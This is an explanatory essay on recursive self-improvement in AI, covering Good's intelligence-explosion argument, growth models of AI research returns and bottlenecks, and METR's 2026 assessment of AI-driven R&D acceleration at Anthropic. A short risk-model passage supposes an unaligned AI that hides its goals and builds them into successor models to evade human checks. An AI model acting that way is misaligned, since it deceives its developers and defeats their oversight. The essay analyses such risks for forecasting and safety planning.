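# How AI risk models and alignment strategies depend on recursive self-improvement

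## What is recursive self-improvement, and why does it matter to AI risk?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help make more capable AI systems, which then contribute more. Humans may still do some or even most of the work. Small instances already exist. Researchers have used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, and to help write the code for new AI systems. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists these cases and uses the term broadly enough to cover gains that soon fizzle out as well as gains that run away.

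Recursive self-improvement matters to AI risk because many accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe, and many plans for preventing one, assume that AI will speed up the development of better AI. Someone who expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it in one summer will fear different things, and trust different remedies, from someone who expects the same change to take thirty years. The arguments often conflate three questions: whether AI helps to build AI, whether that help makes progress accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as researchers or chips, and whether any acceleration would be sharp enough to change what people can do about it.

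### Good's argument and its missing step

The idea of runaway self-improvement goes back to the statistician Irving John Good. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opened with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He expected this to happen before 2000.

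Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People who quote the passage usually leave out this condition, but Barrat includes it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. Good was thus already hoping that the dangerous machines would help make themselves safe, and several current alignment plans depend on the same hope.

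In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning as premises. Suppose the first machine more intelligent than any human exceeds its creator's intelligence by a margin δ. If every machine in the line can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, then by mathematical induction, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. That condition rests on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the assumption that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The gap in Good's reasoning is that he offered no support for this assumption in his famous passage.

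Without that thesis, a machine can design a better machine and not set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% increase in intelligence that yields only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine designs a better one, as Good described, but the gains multiply out (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …) to about 1.21, so even an endless series of machines would never get more than roughly 21% above the starting point. Chalmers also allows that intelligence might have a ceiling, or that more intelligent systems might be no better at design.

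Good also left out time. How quickly fixed gains add up depends on whether each generation takes a decade or half as long as the one before. Chalmers treats the shortening of the design cycle through faster hardware as a separate "speed explosion" that could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. Researchers use growth models to try to determine both the size of each gain and the time it takes.

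The history of computer chess can't be used to determine whether returns to machine design diminish, because the answer depends on how playing strength is measured. A 2018 post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy uses chess as evidence that they do. For more than thirty years, the computing power and algorithms behind chess programs improved exponentially, while the programs' Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, rose almost linearly. If designing machines is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. But Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same linear rise is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

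The logical objection still holds even though the example is weak, and "unquestionably" was too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use growth economics to reach the same conclusion in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, full automation of AI research may fail to produce an explosion if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of inputs such as data or computing power.

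### Four things people call RSI

Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" and perhaps with inventing it. Its meaning has since broadened. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover very different ambitions, from a system that revises its own answer to one that conducts AI research.

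Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describe three ways prominent commentators use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). Some apply it whenever AI feeds back into AI development at all, others only when that feedback produces faster-than-exponential growth, and others only when the process is fully autonomous. People who agree on every fact about a laboratory can therefore disagree about whether RSI has begun there. Even one person can use the term in different ways. In June 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, defined RSI as an AI system that develops its own successor fully autonomously, but in the same month he also allowed a "prosaic" version in which the laboratories' productivity merely compounds (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

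Most of the confusion clears up once four situations have separate names.

| Situation | What it requires | A case that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a research tool | AI does some of the work of building AI | Coding assistants save engineers time, and progress keeps roughly its old pace |
| Full automation of AI research | AI can do everything human AI researchers do, at least as well and as cheaply | A laboratory runs on AI researchers, but each discovery is harder than the last and progress slows |
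| Self-sustaining acceleration | Progress keeps speeding up with researchers and chips held constant | Growth speeds up for two years, then stalls for lack of good training data |
| Intelligence explosion | The acceleration carries AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years | |

The developments in the rows need not happen in the order listed. Acceleration could start while people still do part of the research, since the condition requires only that their number not grow. Full automation could also happen in stages. Ajeya Cotra, another writer in Cunningham's collection, divides it into three milestones. At "adequacy", AI systems can just barely keep a field going without any humans. At "parity", removing the AIs would slow the field more than removing the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed the field up. A laboratory might take years to get from the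 first milestone to the last.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a stricter mathematical sense, only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. Ord doubts that anyone working on the question expects this to happen literally; the models stop matching reality before that point. The looser sense in the table is the one that matters for risk, because a system can be dangerous without infinite ability.

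Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, drew a simpler distinction in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, in November 2026. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and stronger alloys, railways carried the materials for more railways, and programmers write software with software. Ball considers this the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology would autonomously plan and carry out the development of its own successor. As far as he knows, this has never happened. Even people don't do it, because although each generation inherits more knowledge than the last, parents do not design their children's brains.

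Ball applies the distinction to METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. He considers this good evidence of weak recursion but almost no evidence of strong recursion, since he suspects that people at the company did most of the specifying. That seems a fair reading, but the distinction is based on who plans the work, not how fast AI improves, so knowing that a laboratory has only weak recursion doesn't tell a reader how much time people have to prepare. Ball thinks weak recursion could make AI capabilities rise faster over the coming year than they ever have.

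### Takeoff speed, returns, risk models and alignment strategies

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a test in 2018, which Cunningham reproduces. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year; otherwise it is fast. If the world economy doubled between 2031 and 2035 and again during 2036, that would count as slow, although the economist Robin Hanson put the normal doubling time at about fifteen years. A "slow" takeoff in this sense would still be the most abrupt economic change in history, but there would be a few years' notice.

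The test is limited here because it measures the world economy, and AI could become far better at AI research inside a laboratory well before it changed economic output. Cunningham and colleagues discuss this possibility at length under the heading of "narrow" capabilities. Anyone waiting for the economic signal might then wait too long. The post *Takeoff speed* argues that the right time to worry may be now if superintelligence can seem centuries away until a chain reaction suddenly produces it.

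Returns to self-improvement measure how much a gain in AI capability speeds up the next one. To see why their size matters, suppose one gain took a laboratory twelve months, and the next gain of equal size needs 20% more work. Without AI help, it would take 14.4 months.

- If AI makes the laboratory 30% faster, the next gain takes about 11 months. The interval has shrunk, and if the pattern continues progress accelerates.
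- If AI makes it 10% faster, the next gain takes about 13 months. AI has helped, but too little to offset the rising difficulty. These are small returns.
- If AI makes it 5% slower, say because engineers spend their days hunting for errors in machine-written code, the next gain takes about 15 months. These are negative returns.

In the middle case, engineers who were surveyed would truthfully say that AI saves them time, even though progress slowed. So reports that AI is helpful aren't enough to show that progress is accelerating.

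A risk model is a step-by-step account of how AI development could lead to catastrophe. Ord briefly mentions one: a single unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, could deliberately corrupt all the AIs that come after it. Spelled out, the steps are that a company lets an AI system design its successors, the system has undetected goals and builds them into the next model, and that model does the same. Speed matters here only because people have less chance to catch the corruption between generations when the generations follow each other faster, and without any human checks the corruption would work at any pace.

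An alignment strategy is a plan for making AI systems pursue what their developers and society intend, including who does the work and when. A common strategy is to have AI do much of this work. Ball writes that every leading AI company's safety strategy relies on increasingly capable AI systems, for example to monitor other AI agents for misbehaviour and to research alignment and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Such a plan needs its own feedback loop, and AI must become good enough at safety work before AI capabilities outpace what that work has achieved.

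### How takeoff could matter

A strong claim in much of this debate is that takeoff dynamics are central to both the risk models and the alignment plans, so anyone who changes their mind about takeoff should also change their mind about how dangerous AI is and what to do about it. Ball describes one worldview in which RSI is the precursor to inevitable human disempowerment, and reports that some prominent members of the AI safety community said METR's finding about Anthropic made them feel physically ill. He thinks the fear has become unfocused, and that the risks of weak recursion do not justify a ban on using AI to improve AI.

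Ord's list of dangers suggests that takeoff could have such effects through three quantities: the time people have to respond, the size of the jump between successive systems, and the leader's lead over its rivals. His paper ends with a case that shows all three. In it, AI help moves capabilities along the path human researchers would have followed anyway, but ten times as fast, so each calendar year brings a decade of progress at the old pace.

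If AI progress became ten times faster, a law that takes two years to draft and pass would come into force after twenty years' worth of progress at the old pace. A company that released a new model every six months would fit five years of progress into each release, and society couldn't learn from the harms of the systems in between. A rival three months behind would trail by two and a half years of progress. Ord expects this widening gap to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. At the extreme, it would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead large enough for it to impose its will on everyone else.

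In this example, the pace increases tenfold and then stays constant. That is enough to leave people without time to respond, so evidence against an intelligence explosion, or against self-sustaining acceleration, would not by itself show that they have time.

The quantities can also change independently. If the company released a model every few weeks, each jump would stay small while the time to respond still shrank. Stolen model weights or published research could erase a leader's lead without slowing anyone down. A company that kept its best models to itself for two years could present the public with a large jump even if AI had not helped with its research. A risk model depends on takeoff only to the extent that one of its steps fails when people have more time to respond, jumps are smaller or rivals are closer. An alignment plan depends on takeoff only to the extent that it stops working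 when people have less time, jumps are larger or the leader is further ahead.

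## What decides whether self-improvement speeds up or slows down?

Self-improvement speeds up when each advance in AI adds research effort faster than the next advance gets harder to make. Comparing these two rates over many advances requires a model. Several of the best-known recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies.

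### Jones's equation, with AI doing the research

Let A be the level of technology. In AI research it usually stands for the efficiency of algorithms, so when A doubles, a laboratory can do the same work with half the computing power. Let L be the number of researchers. Jones's equation gives the speed at which A improves:

dA/dt = c × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here the constant c measures how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and spending time coordinating. Twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast at λ = 1, but only about 1.4 times as fast at λ = 0.5. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff could improve A by the same percentage every year forever. At β = 0.5, the same staff's yearly percentage gain falls by about 30% each time A doubles.

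With a fixed staff and β above 0, growth therefore keeps slowing. Jones argued that real economies kept growing because better technology supported a larger population, which did more research.

AI could supply the extra researchers much faster. Suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and that the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Doubling the efficiency then doubles the research staff on the same chips. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows, putting computing power × A in place of L, and holding computing power constant, turns Jones's equation into

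dA/dt = k × A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β

and k collects the constants. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, which happens exactly when λ is greater than β. Each doubling of A multiplies research output by 2^λ and makes the next percentage gain 2^β times as hard, so the larger exponent decides the outcome.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, uses the ratio λ/β instead and also calls it r. The threshold is the same, since the ratio and the exponent are both above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, but the same ratio can correspond to different exponents. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and the exponent is 1.1. With λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but the exponent is only 1.05 and progress accelerates more slowly. From here on, r means the exponent.

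Researchers can estimate the ratio λ/β from history. If research effort and efficiency have both grown at steady percentage rates, the ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if effort doubled every 12 months and efficiency doubled every 10, the ratio would be 1.2. Eth and Davidson concluded from such evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research.

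### What r means for the pace

Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. In the second doubling, A must increase by twice as much and grows 2^r times as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long. The same factor applies to every later doubling.

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 months | 48 months | about 1,000 years |
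| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 75 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.05 | 11.6 months | 11.2 months | 8.6 years |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |

Progress can still be slow when r is above 1. At an r of 1.05, progress is self-sustaining and accelerates, but a thousandfold improvement takes more than eight years, not much less than the ten years it would take with a constant doubling time of 12 months. The acceleration would be hard to notice early on, since the third doubling would take 11.2 months instead of 12.

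If r is below 0, growth is slower, but A never falls. When r is −1, for example, the second doubling takes four years and the third takes sixteen. These equations can't describe negative returns, because every additional AI researcher in them adds at least something. Modeling negative returns would require adding a cost of using AI.

The table also starts after AI researchers have arrived, and their arrival can produce a burst of progress in a laboratory even when returns are far too small for an explosion. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r is 0.5 and progress must eventually fade. But if AI suddenly multiplied the research workforce by ten, progress would at first be about three times as fast. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency that used to take 12 months would take about four. The pace would then slow, returning to its original level after about 20 months, when algorithms would be ten times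 as efficient as before the burst.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences also separates the speed of progress from feedback. He derives a "reproduction number" for research gains, borrowing from epidemiology, where an outbreak grows if each infected person infects more than one other. The number is the boost that a gain in AI ability gives to later research, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, a small gain grows over successive generations of AI, and below 1 it dies away. In his basic model, more money, staff or computing power speeds everything up without changing this number. The speed of progress is therefore weak evidence of whether self-improvement has taken off.

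### A loop is as strong as the product of its links

Better algorithms lead to more AI researchers, who improve the algorithms further. Cunningham and colleagues break this loop into smaller steps and give each step an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities. If several loops pass through the same algorithms, their strengths add, and acceleration is self-sustaining when the total is above 1.

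Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI systems 0.8% more capable, and that 1% more capable systems raise the rate of new improvements by 0.9%. The strength of this loop is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Existing algorithms also affect how easy the next ones are to find, which creates a second, direct loop. Its strength in Jones's equation is 1 − β, or 0.4 if β is 0.6. The two loops total 1.12, which is enough for progress to accelerate. If AI systems became only half as useful to research, the first loop would fall to 0.36 and the total to 0.76, and progress would slow. Because the links within a loop are multiplied, strengthening some of them can't compensate for another that is zero.

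The exponent r is a simple case of this rule. Algorithms that are 1% better allow 1% more AI researchers, who raise the rate of improvement by λ%. That loop has a strength of λ and the direct loop has a strength of 1 − β, so their combined strength is 1 + λ − β.

Human labour can limit how much capable AI contributes to new discoveries. AI systems might write all the code while people still choose which projects to pursue or check the results. Burtsev calls the share of a potential gain that survives the whole pipeline "operational closure". It can be low in a laboratory with highly autonomous AI researchers if their work often fails evaluation, and high in one with many human staff if they test and adopt AI-written improvements quickly. Human review might keep up with today's volume of work but fall behind at ten times that volume.

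Data could weaken the link between better algorithms and more capable systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's claim that most apparent algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of text. They also cite Anson Ho and colleagues, who argue that most algorithmic progress lets systems learn more from the same data, in which case data would not become a bottleneck.

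Limited computing power for training could weaken the same link. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress helped mostly at large scale. If a new algorithm only helps in a training run ten times larger than the last, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips gains little from discovering it. Cunningham and colleagues accept the finding but point out that it may reflect what laboratories were looking for, since companies that expected more chips every year had good reason to seek algorithms suited to them. AI systems told to improve themselves on fixed hardware might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

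Even a strong loop may weaken after a while, because AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of the process than others. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes only one of them a hundred times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 50.5, so efficiency doesn't quite double. The loop can also weaken because some processes have little room to improve. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches 50% of the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. For these reasons, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls because of the parts AI hasn't improved. They roughly estimate that the loop's current strength is below the threshold.

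When AI progress also brings in money for more chips and data, several stocks grow at once, and a single sum no longer determines whether progress accelerates. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general condition in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. The method puts the elasticities into a matrix in which each entry records how much one growing stock speeds up the growth of another. Progress accelerates if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, which measures the combined strength of all the loops, is greater than 1.

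For example, suppose two stocks each have a strength of 0.6 on their own and raise each other with a strength of 0.5. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they can, because the dominant eigenvalue is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Burtsev applies similar mathematics to companies. If improvements spread between laboratories through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs, the industry can accelerate even when no single laboratory could do so alone. An estimate of the feedback inside one company might therefore miss part of the loop.

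### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

The best-developed dispute about bottlenecks concerns the computing power needed for experiments. AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, and a laboratory that suddenly gained a million automated researchers would still have only the same chips to run their experiments on. Whether this limit would stop self-improvement from speeding up depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

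*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) models research effort as the output of two inputs, experiment compute and cognitive labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more cognitive labour. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and additional labour becomes nearly useless once compute runs short.

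If the two inputs have equal weight and labour increases a hundredfold with compute unchanged, research effort rises about thirtyfold at σ = 2 and tenfold at σ = 1. At σ = 0.5, it doesn't quite double, and even an unlimited number of AI researchers could do no more than double it.

The conditions for a software intelligence explosion, meaning one that happens without additional chips, follow from this:

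- If σ is above 1, compute does not bind in the long run and the condition is the familiar one, that λ exceeds β.
- If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the work compounds. If labour and compute matter equally, λ must be more than twice β.
- If σ is below 1, no amount of AI labour is enough. Progress accelerates only if β is negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances.

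Whitfill and Wu think a negative β is fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an intelligence explosion without AI.

One attempt to estimate σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can substitute for each other, used the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two are good substitutes, the laboratories should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, well into the range where an intelligence explosion is possible.

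But frontier models also grew over those years, and experiments may have had to grow with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, rather than raw computing power. The cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, yet laboratories spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, as buyers do when an expensive input is hard to replace. The estimate fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

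We can't tell from the data which of the two versions is right. There are 27 yearly observations from four companies, and some of the wages come from job postings and salary websites. The data are weakest on research compute, where Whitfill and Wu had one press report about OpenAI in 2024. They assumed that every laboratory in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. A different constant fraction would give the same estimates, but if the fraction changed over the decade, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because the assumption implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

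Eth and Davidson answer the bottleneck objection by noting that better algorithms have historically also reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so the same chips could run more and more experiments as algorithms improved. This answer doesn't hold in Whitfill and Wu's second model, which assumes that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best current model. Better algorithms then improve the experiment and the frontier model equally, so the number of frontier-scale experiments the same chips can run doesn't change.

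The disagreement is mostly about how large an experiment has to be. Cheaper training loosens the bottleneck if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed size, because they can then run more experiments, but not if they have to test at the frontier. Whitfill and Wu allow for researchers who extrapolate from small experiments, but they hold that skill constant. AIs doing research would loosen the bottleneck if they got steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones, even if the predictions had to concern frontier models. The historical data can't show whether AIs would improve in this way, since Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labour before 2025.

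### The time it takes to go around the loop

When r is above 1 in the equation dA/dt = k × A^r, the doublings of A get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. In the table, that time is about 7.7 years at r = 1.2 and 3.4 years at r = 1.5. Mathematicians call the point at the end of that time a singularity.

Ord shows that this result depends on treating feedback as instantaneous. In practice, a laboratory has to build an improvement into a new system, then train and test that system before it can help with the next improvement. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time.

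If r = 2, A starts at 1 and a generation takes six months, continuous feedback would make A infinite after six months. If feedback instead arrives in six-month steps, A only doubles in that time. It then rises to 6, 42 and 1,806, and passes three million after two and a half years. Growth is still fast, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles fit into any period.

Growth can become unbounded in finite time only if the generation time, the length of each improvement cycle, approaches zero quickly enough. If successive cycles take a year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, the total time still grows without limit, so there is no singularity. If the first cycle takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the last, all of them fit into two years. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI systems doing research that work out how to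 double computer speeds in two years. Running twice as fast, they do it again in one year, then in six months, and computer speed would reach infinity after four years.

The size of each gain matters much less than how quickly the cycles shorten. Ord proves that a singularity occurs if and only if the cycle times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Gains can therefore shrink and still produce a singularity if the cycles shorten quickly, but without that shortening, enormous gains are not enough.

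He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way of making chips might take decades, and developing a better method of training models takes months. AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this is such a small part of AI development that the gains would probably run out soon. In a scenario he considers plausible, progress starts at the human pace, speeds up as AI shortens generation times, settles into a much faster but steady exponential when they can't get any shorter, and finally levels off.

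Burtsev finds a related limit. However quickly researchers work, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a six-month cycle, the gain takes almost two years to double. Hiring more researchers can't overcome this limit, but shortening the cycle can.

Both results make forecasts harder. Ord points out that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be faster than exponential but wouldn't show that a singularity was coming. What happens later depends on how returns change and how far the cycle can shorten, and laboratories can't infer either from a few months of data.

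### More researchers or better ones

In most of these models A measures efficiency, so the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence does not. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or a labour explosion, and says that a model of an actual intelligence explosion is still missing. He treats the efficiency model as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could, and presumably would, also work on becoming more intelligent. But efficiency can rise without the system becoming good at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and even unlimited computing power might not help much on other tasks.

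The standard model treats research as a quantity of labour. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. Progress accelerates only if both grow fast enough, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

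If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research progress. At Tadepalli's central estimate of how well research tasks substitute for one another, unlimited AI labour on half the tasks would raise total research capacity at most about sixfold. With 90% of tasks automated, the limit would be about 370-fold. If only capability improves, the laboratory depends less on people, but it spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Without more AI labour, it can't keep up as ideas get harder to find.

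Tadepalli estimates separate returns for efficiency and capability, with 1 as the threshold for an explosion. For efficiency, he uses the same kind of ratio as Eth and Davidson. He divides the yearly growth of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86), both in logarithmic units, and gets 1.07. Earlier central estimates that he collects range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. For capability, he gets 3.45, using METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete and an estimate of how research work divides into short and long tasks. If he is right, AI is learning to do new research tasks quickly enough for an explosion, but it is unclear whether the cost of running it is falling fast enough.

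Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times at random from their plausible ranges, both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws. He warns that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

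The evidence about that growth rate also conflicts the most. Three of Tadepalli's four sources put it between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, by Gundlach and colleagues, puts it at 0.09 because it leaves out every improvement whose benefit depends on scale. If those are the only gains open to a laboratory whose computing power has stopped growing, the efficiency return is about 0.1 and there is no explosion. But the 0.09 estimate comes from training, while the model's input should be the cost of running AI researchers. Tadepalli's only direct estimate for that cost, 1.17, is based on a small set of open models over a short period.

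His model also leaves out experiment compute, so it would overstate the chance of an explosion if Whitfill and Wu's second estimate is right. Its treatment of research taste, the ability to pick the right experiments, probably understates that chance. The model would count an AI system that chose research directions better than any person only as a cheaper way of doing a task that people already do.

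## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Growth models require measurements from inside AI companies, which publish few of them. The most detailed outside study so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up now comes from AI. If METR is right, AI clearly helps to build AI, at least at one company, but it is much less clear whether progress would keep accelerating without more people and chips.

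### What METR found at Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, and figures on training compute, staffing and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 key employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of this material and its note that Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

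The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement of "around twice" also draws on evidence it could not publish. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and its team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

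Unreleased models account for part of the result. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released a model called Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it adds newer models that the public can't use. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. As thezvi concedes, someone looking only at public models could still argue that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The internal models make that argument hard to defend. But the comparison is fair only if METR dated the older models in the same way, since an internal model enters the record months before customers would have seen it.

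METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes around 80% of the present speed-up to AI but warns that this number is very uncertain, according to Infobae. If the number is right, AI alone would account for a pace about 1.7 times the old one, compared with the total of 1.9 times. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, so AI's share was probably lower at first.

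Most of the help still comes from AI assisting people. Anthropic staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions matter less, although METR saw signs that they will soon matter more. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR's view is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

METR also looked for anything that might stop progress over the next twelve months, such as a shortage of data, training compute or experiment compute, or a limit on what better algorithms can achieve. It found no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but its understanding of the different bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its current view.

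Outsiders can check very little of this. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR says much of the missing evidence has several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions match his own and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks.

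His agreement is not independent confirmation, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and investors may like a company that is speeding up. But Anthropic had not been exaggerating its pace in public. METR found that the company's August risk report understated the acceleration, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

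### What AI companies report about their own work

Anthropic staff believe AI far more than doubles their productivity. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In an earlier survey, staff using Claude Mythos Preview estimated about 4 times. Technical workers in a broader METR survey put the gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

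METR treats the 12-fold figure as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person isn't a gain for the whole company. If coding takes half of an engineer's week and AI makes it 12 times faster, the week's work still takes a little over half a week, so the engineer's total output less than doubles. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey on similar grounds, including its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR had also found in its own research that it is hard to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

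Counts of code don't rely on self-assessment, but they have other problems. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to work out what this implies about research output. A reader's comment on Kwa's post explains why the number is informative. Suppose coding originally took half of researchers' time, and every piece of research needed fixed amounts of code and other work. Then even free and instant coding could only double the amount of useful code, because researchers would spend all their time on the other work, do twice as much of it, and need only twice as much code.

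An eightfold rise therefore suggests either that extra code can replace some of the other work or that much of the extra code is worth little. These explanations have opposite implications for the speed of research. Kwa says the modelling assumptions and the conclusion are his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with him.

Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which grades the company's research work from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that by August 2026, Claude had reached AL4 for 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. At AL4, it can complete most of a task from a broad instruction while people supervise. It had not reached AL5 in any area. The index measures who does the work, so the increase doesn't show how much research has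 sped up. A task that moves from AL3 to AL4 may take just as long as before.

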